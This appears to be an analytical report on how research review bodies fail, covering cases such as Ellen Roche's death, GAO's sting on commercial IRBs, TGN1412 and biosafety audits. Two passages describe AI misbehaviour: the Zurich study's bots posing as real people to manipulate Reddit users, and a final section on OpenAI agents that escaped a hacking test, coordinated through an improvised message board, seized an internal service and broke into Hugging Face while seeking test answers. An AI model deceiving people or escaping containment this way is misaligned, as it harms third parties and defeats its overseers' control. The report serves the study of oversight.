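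Of the chairs surveyed, 81% rated a single blood draw from a healthy 11-year-old as minimal risk. They disagreed more about an allergy skin test, which 23% rated as minimal risk, 43% as a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% as more than a minor increase. At least 57% therefore did not give the right answer about the skin test, whichever answer that is. Pressure is an unlikely explanation, because no researcher or grant depended on the answers. But the rules define minimal risk vaguely, by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations, and the chairs may have disagreed about the definition more than about what a skin test does to a child. They also answered alone, without the study file or the colleagues they would have had at a meeting. The survey is good evidence that boards' judgments are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that boards fail to recognise serious dangers.

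### Ellen Roche and the missing literature

Single cases reveal more about causes, though they can't show how common each cause is, since investigators rarely study a review that went well.

In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after taking part in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. The researchers wanted to know how deep breaths relax the airways, and they had her inhale hexamethonium, a drug that blocks certain nerve signals. She was the third volunteer to inhale it.

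After a site visit in July, OHRP (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the board at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center had obtained published work linking hexamethonium to lung damage. Routine database searches and recent pathology textbooks would have turned it up. The board had neither received nor requested any data on the inhaled drug's effects in animals. The FDA had never approved the drug for inhalation, and the board didn't know that the supplier had labelled this batch for laboratory use only.

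An article quoted in Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death* says the lead researcher made a good-faith effort to find the drug's dangers, but apparently relied on a few sources. One was PubMed, a medical database that then went back only to 1966, while the warnings had appeared in the 1950s. His main evidence that the drug was safe to inhale was a 1978 study from the University of California, San Francisco. According to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins*, the researchers in that study did not report that two volunteers fell ill, one of them seriously.

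The first volunteer to inhale the drug had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The Hopkins researchers did not promptly tell the board, and they gave the drug to someone else before the first volunteer had recovered.

This was mainly an information failure, because the evidence of danger never reached the reviewers. But competence includes asking for missing evidence. A reviewer who knew about inhaled drugs would probably have noticed that the file contained no animal data, and a librarian could have searched the older literature. Greater competence could therefore have prevented the death by raising i, even though no reviewer misread the evidence they had. However, no reviewer in 2000, however competent, could have known about the omission from the 1978 study.

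A rival explanation is that the board's members asked good questions but the board did not pass them on. FDA (2001) inspectors found in the records that two members had asked in writing about the drug's status as an investigational new drug, the FDA's category for unapproved drugs that researchers may test on people. Another asked when the manufacturer had made the drug and how anyone would determine its potency if it was old, and another asked why the researchers had chosen that dose. The inspectors found no record that any of these questions went to the lead researcher in writing.

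The board's procedure made such losses likely. A small subcommittee did the real reviewing, and the full board then approved its recommendations in a single vote at the end of the meeting. In January 2000, 12 members approved 41 items this way, including new studies, renewals and amendments. OHRP found that the Hopkins boards did not individually present or discuss most new studies at a full meeting.

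The question about the drug's status could have mattered most, because an application to the FDA would have brought in reviewers who routinely ask for toxicity data. On this account, the members were competent enough to start the right inquiry, and nobody silenced them. This was a reporting failure in the sense that their doubts never became a finding. Protecting the members' jobs would not have prevented it, but requiring the researcher to answer every written question before the vote might have.

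The board's later record gives this explanation some support. OHRP had suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Hopkins in July. In a letter that October, OHRP (2001) praised the Bayview board in particular for the quality of its reviews since the suspension. Eleven weeks is not long enough to learn much pharmacology, so the improvement probably came from reading and discussing each study properly. But a board under federal scrutiny would also be unusually careful, and this one may have gained new members.

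Even so, none of the written questions the inspectors listed was about lung damage. Better procedure would have improved the chance of finding the danger, and a member with the right knowledge would have improved it further. Independence seems to have mattered least. OHRP did find that Hopkins board members had taken part in reviews of studies in which they had a conflicting interest, but it reported no such conflict in the Roche study.

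### Three commercial boards and a fictitious gel

Congress asked GAO to test whether a dishonest company could get a dangerous study past an IRB. Investigators made up a device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and Adhesiabloc, a gel that would supposedly help women heal after pelvic surgery. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that the gel matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators chose three commercial boards because the boards' initial paperwork looked light, and sent them the study.

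The plan was alarming even to a layperson. While the surgeon was out of the room, someone else would pour up to a litre of gel into the patient's abdomen. The protocol described only 2.5% of the gel's contents, and it mentioned animal tests but gave no results.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing transcript, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), identifies the boards as Fox, Argus and Coast. Fox asked for the animal results, and its manager, who worried about infection, called the protocol "junk". Argus asked who made the gel, where the operations would take place and who would take the tissue samples, and one member called the study the riskiest thing he had ever seen on the board. Coast, whose minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe", asked the company to simplify its consent form to a fifth-grade reading level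 and then approved the study by seven votes to none.

All three boards earned their income from fees paid by the companies whose studies they reviewed. GAO had told all three that it was shopping for a board, so each knew that the customer could go elsewhere. Fox and Argus rejected the study anyway, which shows that a board can depend on sponsors for its income and still recognise and reject a dangerous study. The case is therefore more informative than a comparison between a commercial board and a university board, which would differ in both their income and their members.

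Coast's approval was a detection failure, because the gaps were visible in the protocol. But Coast had qualified people. Its main reviewer for the study was an obstetrician and gynaecologist who was chief of staff at a California hospital and chaired its IRB. According to Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, the reviewer knew the listed ingredient well and was familiar with a similar product used in surgery. The board's chair voted for the study on his recommendation without reading the full protocol. A requirement for medical expertise would have changed nothing, because Coast already had plenty. Coast lacked the habit of asking what was missing, which is a part of competence that a medical degree does not provide.

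Coast also had commercial reasons not to review protocols closely. It sent GAO a coupon for a free review worth $1,300, with the slogan "coast through your next study". Dueber had told the committee's staff that members decided on a protocol within 24 to 48 hours of receiving it. Representative Edward Markey used Coast's own records to count 356 protocols over five years, all of them approved, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Dueber disputed the count, telling the committee that Coast had approved more studies than that and that the figures might come from a set of audits. He promised a full list.

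Ethics boards rarely refuse a study outright, and Coast did ask for changes to the consent form, so its perfect approval rate is less damning than it sounds. The near absence of dissent is harder to explain. If each member had objected to one study in a hundred, Markey's figures would include about 25 dissents. Perhaps members usually followed the main reviewer instead of forming their own view, in which case the seven votes amounted to one opinion. Or perhaps Coast, which sold fast reviews, kept members who didn't slow them down. The same figures for Fox and Argus would help show how unusual Coast was.

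The record therefore supports explanations based on both incentives and skill. As Arruñada argued about auditors, people may avoid looking for problems they would rather not report. Dueber answered that the members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income. That would weaken any direct financial motive, but members could still learn from the deadlines what the company wanted.

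Another weakness of the comparison is that Fox and Argus may have judged a less reassuring file than Coast did. According to Kutz's testimony, GAO gave a forged FDA marketing clearance to "the one IRB", which was Coast. Coast's board took the clearance as a reason to skip any further risk assessment, and nobody checked the FDA's public database, where a quick search would have found no such clearance. However, Coast's main reviewer had told his colleagues by email that a lack of FDA approval would not affect his recommendation, so the forgery can explain the board's vote better than his own vote.

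Coast also maintained that the gel was safe. The day before the hearing, it obtained a toxicology report that found no scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. GAO had not verified the health risks that Fox and Argus described. But nobody could assess the 97.5% of the gel that the protocol left out, and Coast commissioned the report five months after the vote. Even if the gel was harmless, the board had approved it without the evidence to know that.

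Three boards and one study make a very small sample, and two detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%. The test did not measure false alarms, because GAO sent no harmless study for comparison. The protocol was also unusually bad, so a board that rejects this gel may still miss a subtle interaction between two drugs. All three boards, including the stricter ones, accepted the forged licence, which was dated 1990 even though Virginia doctors have to renew theirs every two years.

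The refusals by Fox and Argus would not have stopped a real company, which Kutz believed could ignore them and proceed on Coast's approval. If every board independently caught two-thirds of bad studies, a sponsor that tried three boards with a bad study would still get at least one approval about 70% of the time. If each board caught 90%, the figure would be 27%. Skilled reviewers protect people much less when a sponsor can discard their findings, so this was also a failure of authority. The FDA had considered making researchers disclose earlier decisions by other boards, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it had seen little evidence of a problem. An FDA official testified that a device this risky would also have needed the agency's own approval before a trial. That requirement would have been a real barrier for an honest company, but the forged clearance was meant to suggest that the device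 had already met it.

GAO also set up a fictitious board, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. HHS registered the board online, then accepted it when the fictitious device company named it as the reviewing board in an application for the status a company needs before it can seek federal research money. The law required HHS to consider whether a board named in such an application was adequate. A real company, attracted by the low price and quick service, sent the board a study involving invasive surgery. OHRP later added a notice to its web pages saying that registration does not mean it has evaluated a board's competence.

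After the hearing, the FDA took action against Coast, which agreed to stop reviewing new studies and to halt enrolment in existing ones. R&D World reported that the action affected about 300 studies. Coast later closed.

### TGN1412 and the limits of expertise

In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that acts on immune cells called T cells. All six went into intensive care with severe immune reactions, and one lost his toes and some of his fingers, according to the NZ Herald.

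The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the specialist regulator that licenses drugs in the United Kingdom, and the Brent Medical Ethics Committee had both approved the trial. Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* recounts that the MHRA investigated afterwards and concluded that nobody could have predicted the reaction. If the MHRA was right, the trial belongs among the cases of unforeseeable harm.

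The MHRA was judging its own decision, though, and others have been more critical. Williams argues that better operational guidance and access to independent scientific expertise would have made a difference at the Brent committee. The government appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to review how such trials should work. Among other things, the group recommended a new panel to give the MHRA independent expert advice on higher-risk drugs, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. The group evidently thought that even a specialist regulator could benefit from more expertise, though this does not prove that more expertise would have prevented the injuries in March.

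Perhaps no one could have predicted that this antibody would set off this reaction, but it was much easier to recognise that a new kind of drug might do something unexpected. The trial's staff gave the men the drug about ten minutes apart, which left almost no time to see how one man responded before treating the next. A reviewer did not need special knowledge of T cells to ask what would happen if the first volunteer reacted badly, and one who asked might have insisted on a gap of a day or more. With that gap, the first man would still have fallen ill, but the other five might not have.

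The reaction was therefore probably unforeseeable, but the failure to space out the doses looks like a detection failure. The reviewers lacked knowledge of method, meaning how to design a trial when nobody knows what the drug will do. Such knowledge can limit harm that no expert can predict. Independence from the sponsor would not have given them this knowledge, although an independent reviewer might have been more willing to demand a slower and more expensive trial.

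### The Zurich study of AI persuasion

Researchers at the University of Zurich spent four months testing whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments without telling users they were AI, as The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In one version of the experiment, a second AI model guessed each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so the bot could tailor its argument.

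The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the study a year earlier, as one of four in a larger project. A university spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the committee found the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not inform the users, and later acknowledged breaking the forum's rules, arguing that the importance of the subject justified it. They were free to disregard the advice. The spokesperson told Ho (2025) that the committee's assessments are recommendations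 and that "the researchers themselves are responsible" for carrying out the project.

This looks like the clearest authority failure of the four cases. The committee recognised the two problems that later caused the outcry, the lack of consent and the breach of the forum's rules, and told the researchers about both. Its d and r were high enough, but its a was close to zero because the researchers didn't have to follow its advice. A US IRB could have made the changes it advised a condition of approval.

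A less flattering interpretation is that the committee never regarded secret manipulation as a serious harm and meant its advice as a suggestion for improvement. The researchers described the study as approved, so they did not take whatever the committee wrote as a refusal. After the outcry, the committee looked at the study again and assessed the risks as minimal, according to The Decoder. If this interpretation is right, a binding vote might have produced the same approval. It is also unclear how much the committee knew about the invented identities in April 2024. If the file did not mention them, part of the problem was that the committee lacked information.

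Still, the committee's advice was specific, and if the researchers had followed it, users would have known they were arguing with AI. More knowledge of persuasion or language models could have made the advice more forceful, but the researchers would still not have been obliged to follow it.

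## What audits of biosafety committees and laboratory accidents show

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has to assess the organism in an experiment, what the genetic change will do to it, how well the laboratory will contain it and whether the staff can handle it. Containment has four biosafety levels, from BSL-1, for organisms that rarely harm anyone, to BSL-4, for agents such as Ebola virus. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues explain in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (2026) that the researcher proposes the level and the committee checks it.

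### Where a protocol needs a specialist

Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes how biosafety committee members at New York Medical College had to decide whether a study using adeno-associated virus belonged at BSL-1 or BSL-2. Researchers use the virus to carry genes into cells. The NIH guidelines put it in the lowest risk group only if the inserted gene does not make a toxin or anything that might cause tumours, and the laboratory produced the virus without a helper virus. Adeno-associated virus needs a helper virus to multiply, and the helper can make people ill. A layperson who did not know these conditions would probably choose BSL-1, the lower level, because adeno-associated virus causes no known disease.

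A reviewer therefore has to recognise that a gene promotes cell growth and know enough about how laboratories make the virus to ask about the helper. Both points may be missing from the file, since a researcher will not mention a problem they have overlooked.

Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark that each protocol was 50 to 100 pages long. He gave it to members who knew the subject, or to someone at another institution if nobody on campus did. The committee also considered the laboratory space and the researcher's experience and training.

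A community member of Columbia University's biosafety committee asked how a laboratory would keep SARS and MERS viruses from mingling. This member had a background in clinical research, and Undark found that community members are often scientists or biosafety experts. When a seat meant for an outsider goes to an expert, it is hard to tell whether independence or competence prompted a good question.

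### Committees that never met

IBCs have to give their minutes to members of the public who ask. In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a small bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, asked hundreds of them for theirs. Undark puts the number at 390, while The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* puts it at 439 and reports that fewer than 5% of the committees provided an "adequate" level of public oversight. Hammond judged the 218 college and university committees by how they responded to his request, according to a press report that appears in GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005).

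This survey measured openness, so a careless committee with tidy minutes could have passed, while a committee of first-rate virologists would have failed if it ignored the surveyor's fax. NIH's biotechnology office replied that many universities had simply misunderstood broadly written guidelines. Its director had already sent committees guidance on the subject, Patterson's *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (2004).

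But the requests also turned up committees that barely existed. Hammond described several of them to Congress in his *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007). Utah State University said its IBC had approved at least 48 protocols before it first met. At North Carolina State University, the chair alone had reviewed a year's protocols. The University of Georgia's committee never reviewed a federal poultry laboratory's experiments recreating the major genes of the 1918 influenza virus.

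In 2006 Hammond tried to estimate how much work went unreviewed. He asked every IBC registered with NIH for three years of minutes and picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above. He then checked whether their minutes mentioned the federal grants that seemed to require such a laboratory. Thirty-two institutions had no such grants. Among the other 68, the minutes covered all of the grants at two institutions, at least half at 11, fewer than half at 28 and none at 27.

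These figures probably overstate the amount of unreviewed work. Minutes at 73% of the institutions did not routinely name the organisms discussed, so a committee could have reviewed an anthrax grant without leaving a record that Hammond could match to it. He was also campaigning for fewer such laboratories. Still, David Gillum, a past president of the main US association of biosafety professionals, told Undark that "a lot of what he's saying makes sense".

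Undark reports that surveys of hundreds of institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) in 2002, 2007 and 2010 found that many of those that responded did not train their members, and many let research through without the full committee's input. NIH forbids both practices. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to make sure that relevant experiments reached the committee.

Government checks of biosafety committees have mostly concerned membership and compliance. GAO surveyed committee chairs in 1987 for *Role of Biosafety Committees* and found a wider range of scientific disciplines than when the committees began. NIH announced a round of site visits in its *rDNA Compliance Reminder*, and its *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014) lets institutions check their own committees against the guidelines. In 2022 an NIH official told Undark that the agency did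 not audit the committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder".

NIH has sometimes stepped in after a complaint or a visible failure. The Venter Institute, a genomics centre, admitted to NIH in 2004 that nine projects had missed review and said that another 116 did not need it. Hammond found no sign in the correspondence that NIH checked the 116 before closing the case. NIH was firmer with Virginia Tech and made its committee re-evaluate all relevant research on campus. Adelman says researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping".

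When a committee never meets, no evidence reaches it, so i is zero and its members' skill makes no difference. Most of these audits therefore provide little evidence about competence, and arguably more about independence. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has served on the Rutgers IBC for 20 years, argues that the system leaves review to the institution that will do the research, so lax oversight is to be expected. He wants a federal agency other than NIH to enforce biosafety by law. The members of a dormant committee may be under no pressure, but the university saved money and trouble by leaving it dormant.

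Boston has something close to the outside check that Ebright wants. All BSL-3 and BSL-4 research there needs approval from an independent committee convened by the city's health commission. Boston University's head of research compliance told Undark that local rules don't necessarily add safety, while a commission official said its laboratory inspections provide assurance that federal oversight cannot. Both have a stake in whether local oversight is seen as useful, and neither said how many harms it had caught.

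Virginia Tech is a small piece of evidence that an internal committee can recover, though it took pressure from NIH to start the recovery. Adelman was telling some senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough while he was seeking tenure, which depends on senior colleagues' approval. He concluded that institutional biosafety committees can work if they have a committed chair and strong university support.

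The trade-off between competence and independence is sharper in commercial committees. By 2022, three companies together ran more than 1,000 institutional biosafety committees. One of them, Advarra, uses a core group of experts who sit on hundreds of committees, and it aims to review proposals within six business days. These experts may spot an unusual protocol sooner than a professor who reads a few each year. However, the companies face the same commercial pressure as Coast did, although Advarra says that a committee's decision does not affect anyone's pay.

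### An Ebola approval in Wisconsin

The committee at the University of Wisconsin-Madison did meet, but Hammond accused it of making the wrong decision when it allowed the virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka to work at BSL-3 with DNA copies of the whole Ebola genome. NIH's rules required BSL-4, which the university did not have. NIH was funding the work but had not noticed the violation.

The problem emerged only when Kawaoka asked to move the work down to BSL-2 and the university's biological safety officer, Jan Klein, asked NIH for advice, according to CIDRAP News' *Wisconsin lab broke Ebola rules, watchdog group says* (2007). The university disagreed with NIH's answer but stopped the work in October 2006.

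The reviewers appear to have missed a rule violation even though they had the file. The rule allowed a lower biosafety level only for an "irreversibly defective fraction" of the viral DNA, and Kawaoka's copy was full-length. This does not show that they missed a harm, however. His material lacked two proteins needed to start an infection, and an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that turning such copies into infectious virus was possible but not easy.

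In 2009 NIH reported that its advisers considered it safe to handle full-length copies at BSL-2 in a harmless strain of *E. coli*. If the Wisconsin work was of this kind, the committee had been stricter than those advisers later thought safety required. But the advisers worried that someone with the right knowledge could deliberately use the copies to make live virus, so NIH approved BSL-2 for only one researcher at one laboratory, with added security.

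An auditor who counts broken rules would mark the Wisconsin approval as a failure, but one who checks whether the committee recognised the danger might not. Counting violations also leaves out the part of competence that Klein showed by knowing when to ask for advice.

Biosafety rules sometimes rest on thin evidence, and training reviewers can't make up for research that hasn't been done. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, looked for the science behind laboratory practices for nine pathogens and found gaps for all of them. For *Brucella melitensis*, they could not establish the right working strength of many disinfectants.

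### Texas A&M's unreported infections

On 9 February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist, and she then cleaned the chamber. She caught brucellosis, which causes flu-like symptoms and can spread to the nervous system. She fell ill more than six weeks later, her doctor mistook the illness for flu, and a state laboratory confirmed the infection only on 16 April. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress about the case in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007).

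*Brucella* is a select agent, one of the dangerous germs and toxins that laboratories may handle only with federal permission, in this case from the CDC. Texas A&M had permission to work with *Brucella* but not to make it airborne. It never told the CDC about the experiment, so the CDC had no reason to check the plan, the risk assessment or the training. The federal review failed for lack of information, because the CDC had the power to stop the work but did not know about it.

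CDC inspectors visited 13 days after the accident and noted 47 departures from the rules. They did not note the unapproved experiment or the people working without clearance, including the infected researcher. Workload may have been one reason. GAO later found that the number of BSL-3 laboratories under this CDC programme rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, while the number of inspectors rose from 25 to 28.

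The biosafety officer on campus told GAO he had no training in biosafety. He was an industrial hygienist who had taken on the role when his predecessor retired, and he did not know his duties as a deputy to the official responsible for select agents. A trained officer would probably have known that the experiment needed approval, and the CDC would have seen the plan when the university applied. GAO's testimony mentions no decision on the experiment by the university's institutional biosafety committee.

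The infected researcher had a doctorate and a lot of experience with tuberculosis bacteria, and she took the precautions she knew. She wore loose-fitting protective glasses, which are adequate against a germ that people usually have to breathe in, but *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes. GAO at first suggested that training in *Brucella* might have made her more careful. Its 2009 report added that, according to experts, good tuberculosis precautions should have worked against *Brucella* too if she had followed them correctly. She may therefore have made a mistake that training would not have prevented.

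Lack of expertise is a much poorer explanation for the university's delay in reporting the infection. The researcher told university officials about her diagnosis, and federal rules required the university to report it immediately, but it did so a year later, after Hammond had asked for its records. In November 2006, GAO staff visited Texas A&M and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the infection were at the meeting, and none mentioned it.

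University officials said they had believed they needed to report only confirmed illnesses, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). That belief could explain why they did not report raised antibody levels in staff who worked with the bacterium that causes Q fever, since such results are hard to interpret. It does not explain why they did not report the brucellosis, which a state laboratory had confirmed. Answering GAO's question also required no training in biosafety.

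Texas A&M's interim president, Eddie Davis, said the safety problems probably came from inadequate expertise in the laboratory, as CIDRAP News reported in *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems* (2007). He may have been partly right, but a university under investigation has reason to blame a lack of expertise rather than concealment. GAO noted that institutions may keep quiet about accidents for fear that they will get bad publicity or that a funder will suspend the research. The CDC halted all the university's select-agent work in June 2007, and Texas A&M agreed to pay a $1 million fine the next year, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008).

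More expertise in the safety office might therefore have prevented the infection. The year of silence was a reporting failure, and a safety officer who could go to the CDC without fear for his job would have done more to prevent it than a course on *Brucella*. Brucellosis seldom passes from person to person, but with a more contagious disease, the silence could have done more harm than the accident.

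Few of the other accidents in Hammond's testimony depended on a committee's judgment. Workers pricked themselves with contaminated needles, and at the University of North Carolina an exhaust fan failed after someone had turned off the alarm. A committee can ask about needles and alarms when it reviews a plan, but its members are not there when the work happens. At the University of Iowa, researchers altered tularemia bacteria without approval, which was an authority failure if they knew they needed permission. The list comes mainly from institutions that recorded their accidents and released the records, so it may leave out the worst-run laboratories.

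### Ten grams at Texas Tech

In January 2010 a chemistry student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when a compound detonated in front of him. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the events in its report *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*.

The student and a first-year colleague had been making batches of up to 300 milligrams of a nickel compound for a project on detecting explosives. They needed more for their tests, so they made about ten grams at once. Small amounts had not exploded on impact when wet with water or hexane, a solvent, and the two assumed that larger amounts would behave the same way. The student broke up clumps with a pestle, took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir the compound again.

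The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, a hundredth of what the students made. They had told some students and assumed the senior ones would tell the rest, but none of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. The students did not consult the professors before making the larger batch, and no written rule required them to.

No committee reviewed the experiment. The research agreements required prior approval for studies on people, work with animals and experiments with recombinant DNA, but not for making explosives. The university's chemical safety plan required approval for some procedures, but it followed a federal standard that covered health hazards, not explosion hazards. The Department of Homeland Security, which funded the explosives research, had set no safety conditions specific to the work.

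The professors could have stopped the students but did not know about the larger batch, so this was an information failure. A more skilled biosafety committee would have changed nothing, because no rule sent explosives work to any committee. The CSB found that the university had not always recorded earlier accidents or passed on their lessons, and that the professors, the department and the administration all exercised too little oversight. It did not report that anyone had suppressed a warning about this batch. The CSB deliberately looks for organisational causes behind individual mistakes, so its investigators were always likely to find missing rules.

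Competence still mattered, because the students had no formal training in explosives and misjudged what a larger quantity would do. Someone at the university also needed to recognise that work with explosives should require review. After the accident, the universities in the programme stopped working with explosive materials until they had made safety changes and a board of independent specialists could audit their procedures. The stoppage lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. CSB (2011) also recommended that the American Chemical Society write guidelines for evaluating hazards in laboratories.

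### Reforms and published minutes

Organisations with plenty of experts have accidents too. In 2014 staff at the CDC tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a method that nobody had validated for anthrax, then moved the samples to a laboratory with a lower biosafety level. They exposed 75 colleagues, none of whom fell ill. After this and two other incidents, expert committees recommended 33 reforms. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) found that the government had not addressed six and had done too little about another 11.

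The missing reforms included a research programme on biosafety methods and a panel of outside experts to advise the select-agent programme, both of which would give reviewers more knowledge. The government had also not created a no-fault system for reporting incidents, which would make it safer for staff to admit mistakes.

In May 2025 a presidential executive order called for new rules on research that could make germs more dangerous, for example by helping them infect new hosts or resist vaccines. Hosseini and colleagues also describe an effort to modernise NIH's guidelines so that they "keep pace" with advancing science. Reviewers who apply such rules may have to predict what a genetic change will do before anyone has made it. This is harder than choosing a containment level for a familiar virus, so the reforms could increase the need for specialists.

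Since June 2025, NIH has also required institutions to post their IBCs' approved minutes online. In 2021, Undark asked eight New York institutions for minutes and waited nearly two months for the first set. Outsiders can now check more easily which committees meet, and can repeat Hammond's comparison of minutes with grants without waiting for replies.

Minutes can also give some idea of how closely members examine a protocol. An analyst could count how often a committee asks for missing information, raises the containment level or consults an outside expert. These counts would need careful interpretation, because the minutes of a good discussion can be uninformative, and members may ask more questions, or more guarded ones, when they know the public will read them. Minutes record only the dangers that somebody noticed, so estimating what a committee misses would require a seeded test or a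 separate review of the same protocols by specialists.

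## Where review inside AI companies has failed

AI companies don't publish minutes of their safety reviews, so outsiders learn about failures mostly from incidents that became public. Four of these incidents are documented well enough to show, at least in part, who knew what and who made the decisions.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

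The dates below come from a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on 26 August. An agent here is a copy of a model working on a task with software tools.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw forbidden internet access | No response on record |
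| 27 June | On-call responders traced a security alert to the hacking test and found agents using a message board and moving through the network | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They rebuilt the service and closed the gaps they had found, and testing resumed |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Testing continued |
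| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its models with the breach | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

The advice on 27 June looks most like a detection failure, because the responders had the main facts. Agents that were supposed to work separately were communicating and moving through OpenAI's network. Someone who understood the test would have seen that its isolation had broken down, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face two weeks later.

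However, a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and people who see alarming activity from such tests every week may come to treat it as normal. If the responders had cleared 50 similar alerts that month, all harmless, their advice would look much more reasonable. Without knowing how many alerts they handled, it is hard to say whether they were careless or had learned a sensible rule that failed once.

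They may also have recognised the danger but doubted that they could stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation did not need to stop, while OpenAI writes that they "advised" this, so it is unclear who made the decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so the old rules were presumably unclear. A detection failure is the most likely explanation for 27 June, but not a certain one. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone pressured the responders, though a company might not mention it.

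It is more certain that information failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders had seen it on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company "knew" in late May that models were reaching the internet, though it would be more accurate to say that some of its staff knew. This was an authority failure if the May team warned its superiors and they ignored the warning, a reporting failure if the team saw the danger and told nobody, and a detection failure if the team thought the behaviour was a curiosity.

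OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary that they "should have", which accepts slightly more blame. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, OpenAI limited METR's and Redwood Research's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account of the signs in May.

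Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the attack. The responders took the affected service offline on 5 July and closed the gaps they knew about, but agents regained internet access within a day of the tests restarting. The larger problem was that the models kept looking for ways out, which is closer to alignment research than to security engineering. The responders had treated the problem as a software fault. They may have had a high d for ordinary break-ins and a low one for misbehaving models.

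This supports the competence thesis, but OpenAI did not need to train anyone to have the missing knowledge available on 5 July, because it already employed people who study misaligned models. A rule to bring in an alignment researcher whenever agents broke out of their limits might have been enough, and it would have cost much less than a course for every responder.

One of OpenAI's reforms also works without anyone having to know more. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, they needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule should raise the detection rate, but it should also produce more false alarms and interrupt more research.

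OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which covered many training runs and most internal coding agents but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from this incident to train its monitors to catch the same behaviour. Their ability to catch other kinds of misbehaviour is harder to estimate.

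### Whether a review body saw the signs

OpenAI's published accounts do not establish whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee saw any of the signs before the attack. OpenAI names both bodies in its technical report when explaining that the investigation and repairs went through its safety governance processes. For the earlier decisions, it mentions an internal team, on-call staff and the leaders of the incident response. The case is therefore evidence about OpenAI's staff and procedures, but it provides little evidence about the ability or independence of the SAG's members, who may never have had the chance to use either.

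OpenAI's rules may not have required anyone to tell them. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for most dangerous models before release. It requires them during development only for models that reach the Critical threshold. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's legal framework, published in May 2026, covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight, and such a case arguably arose that month.

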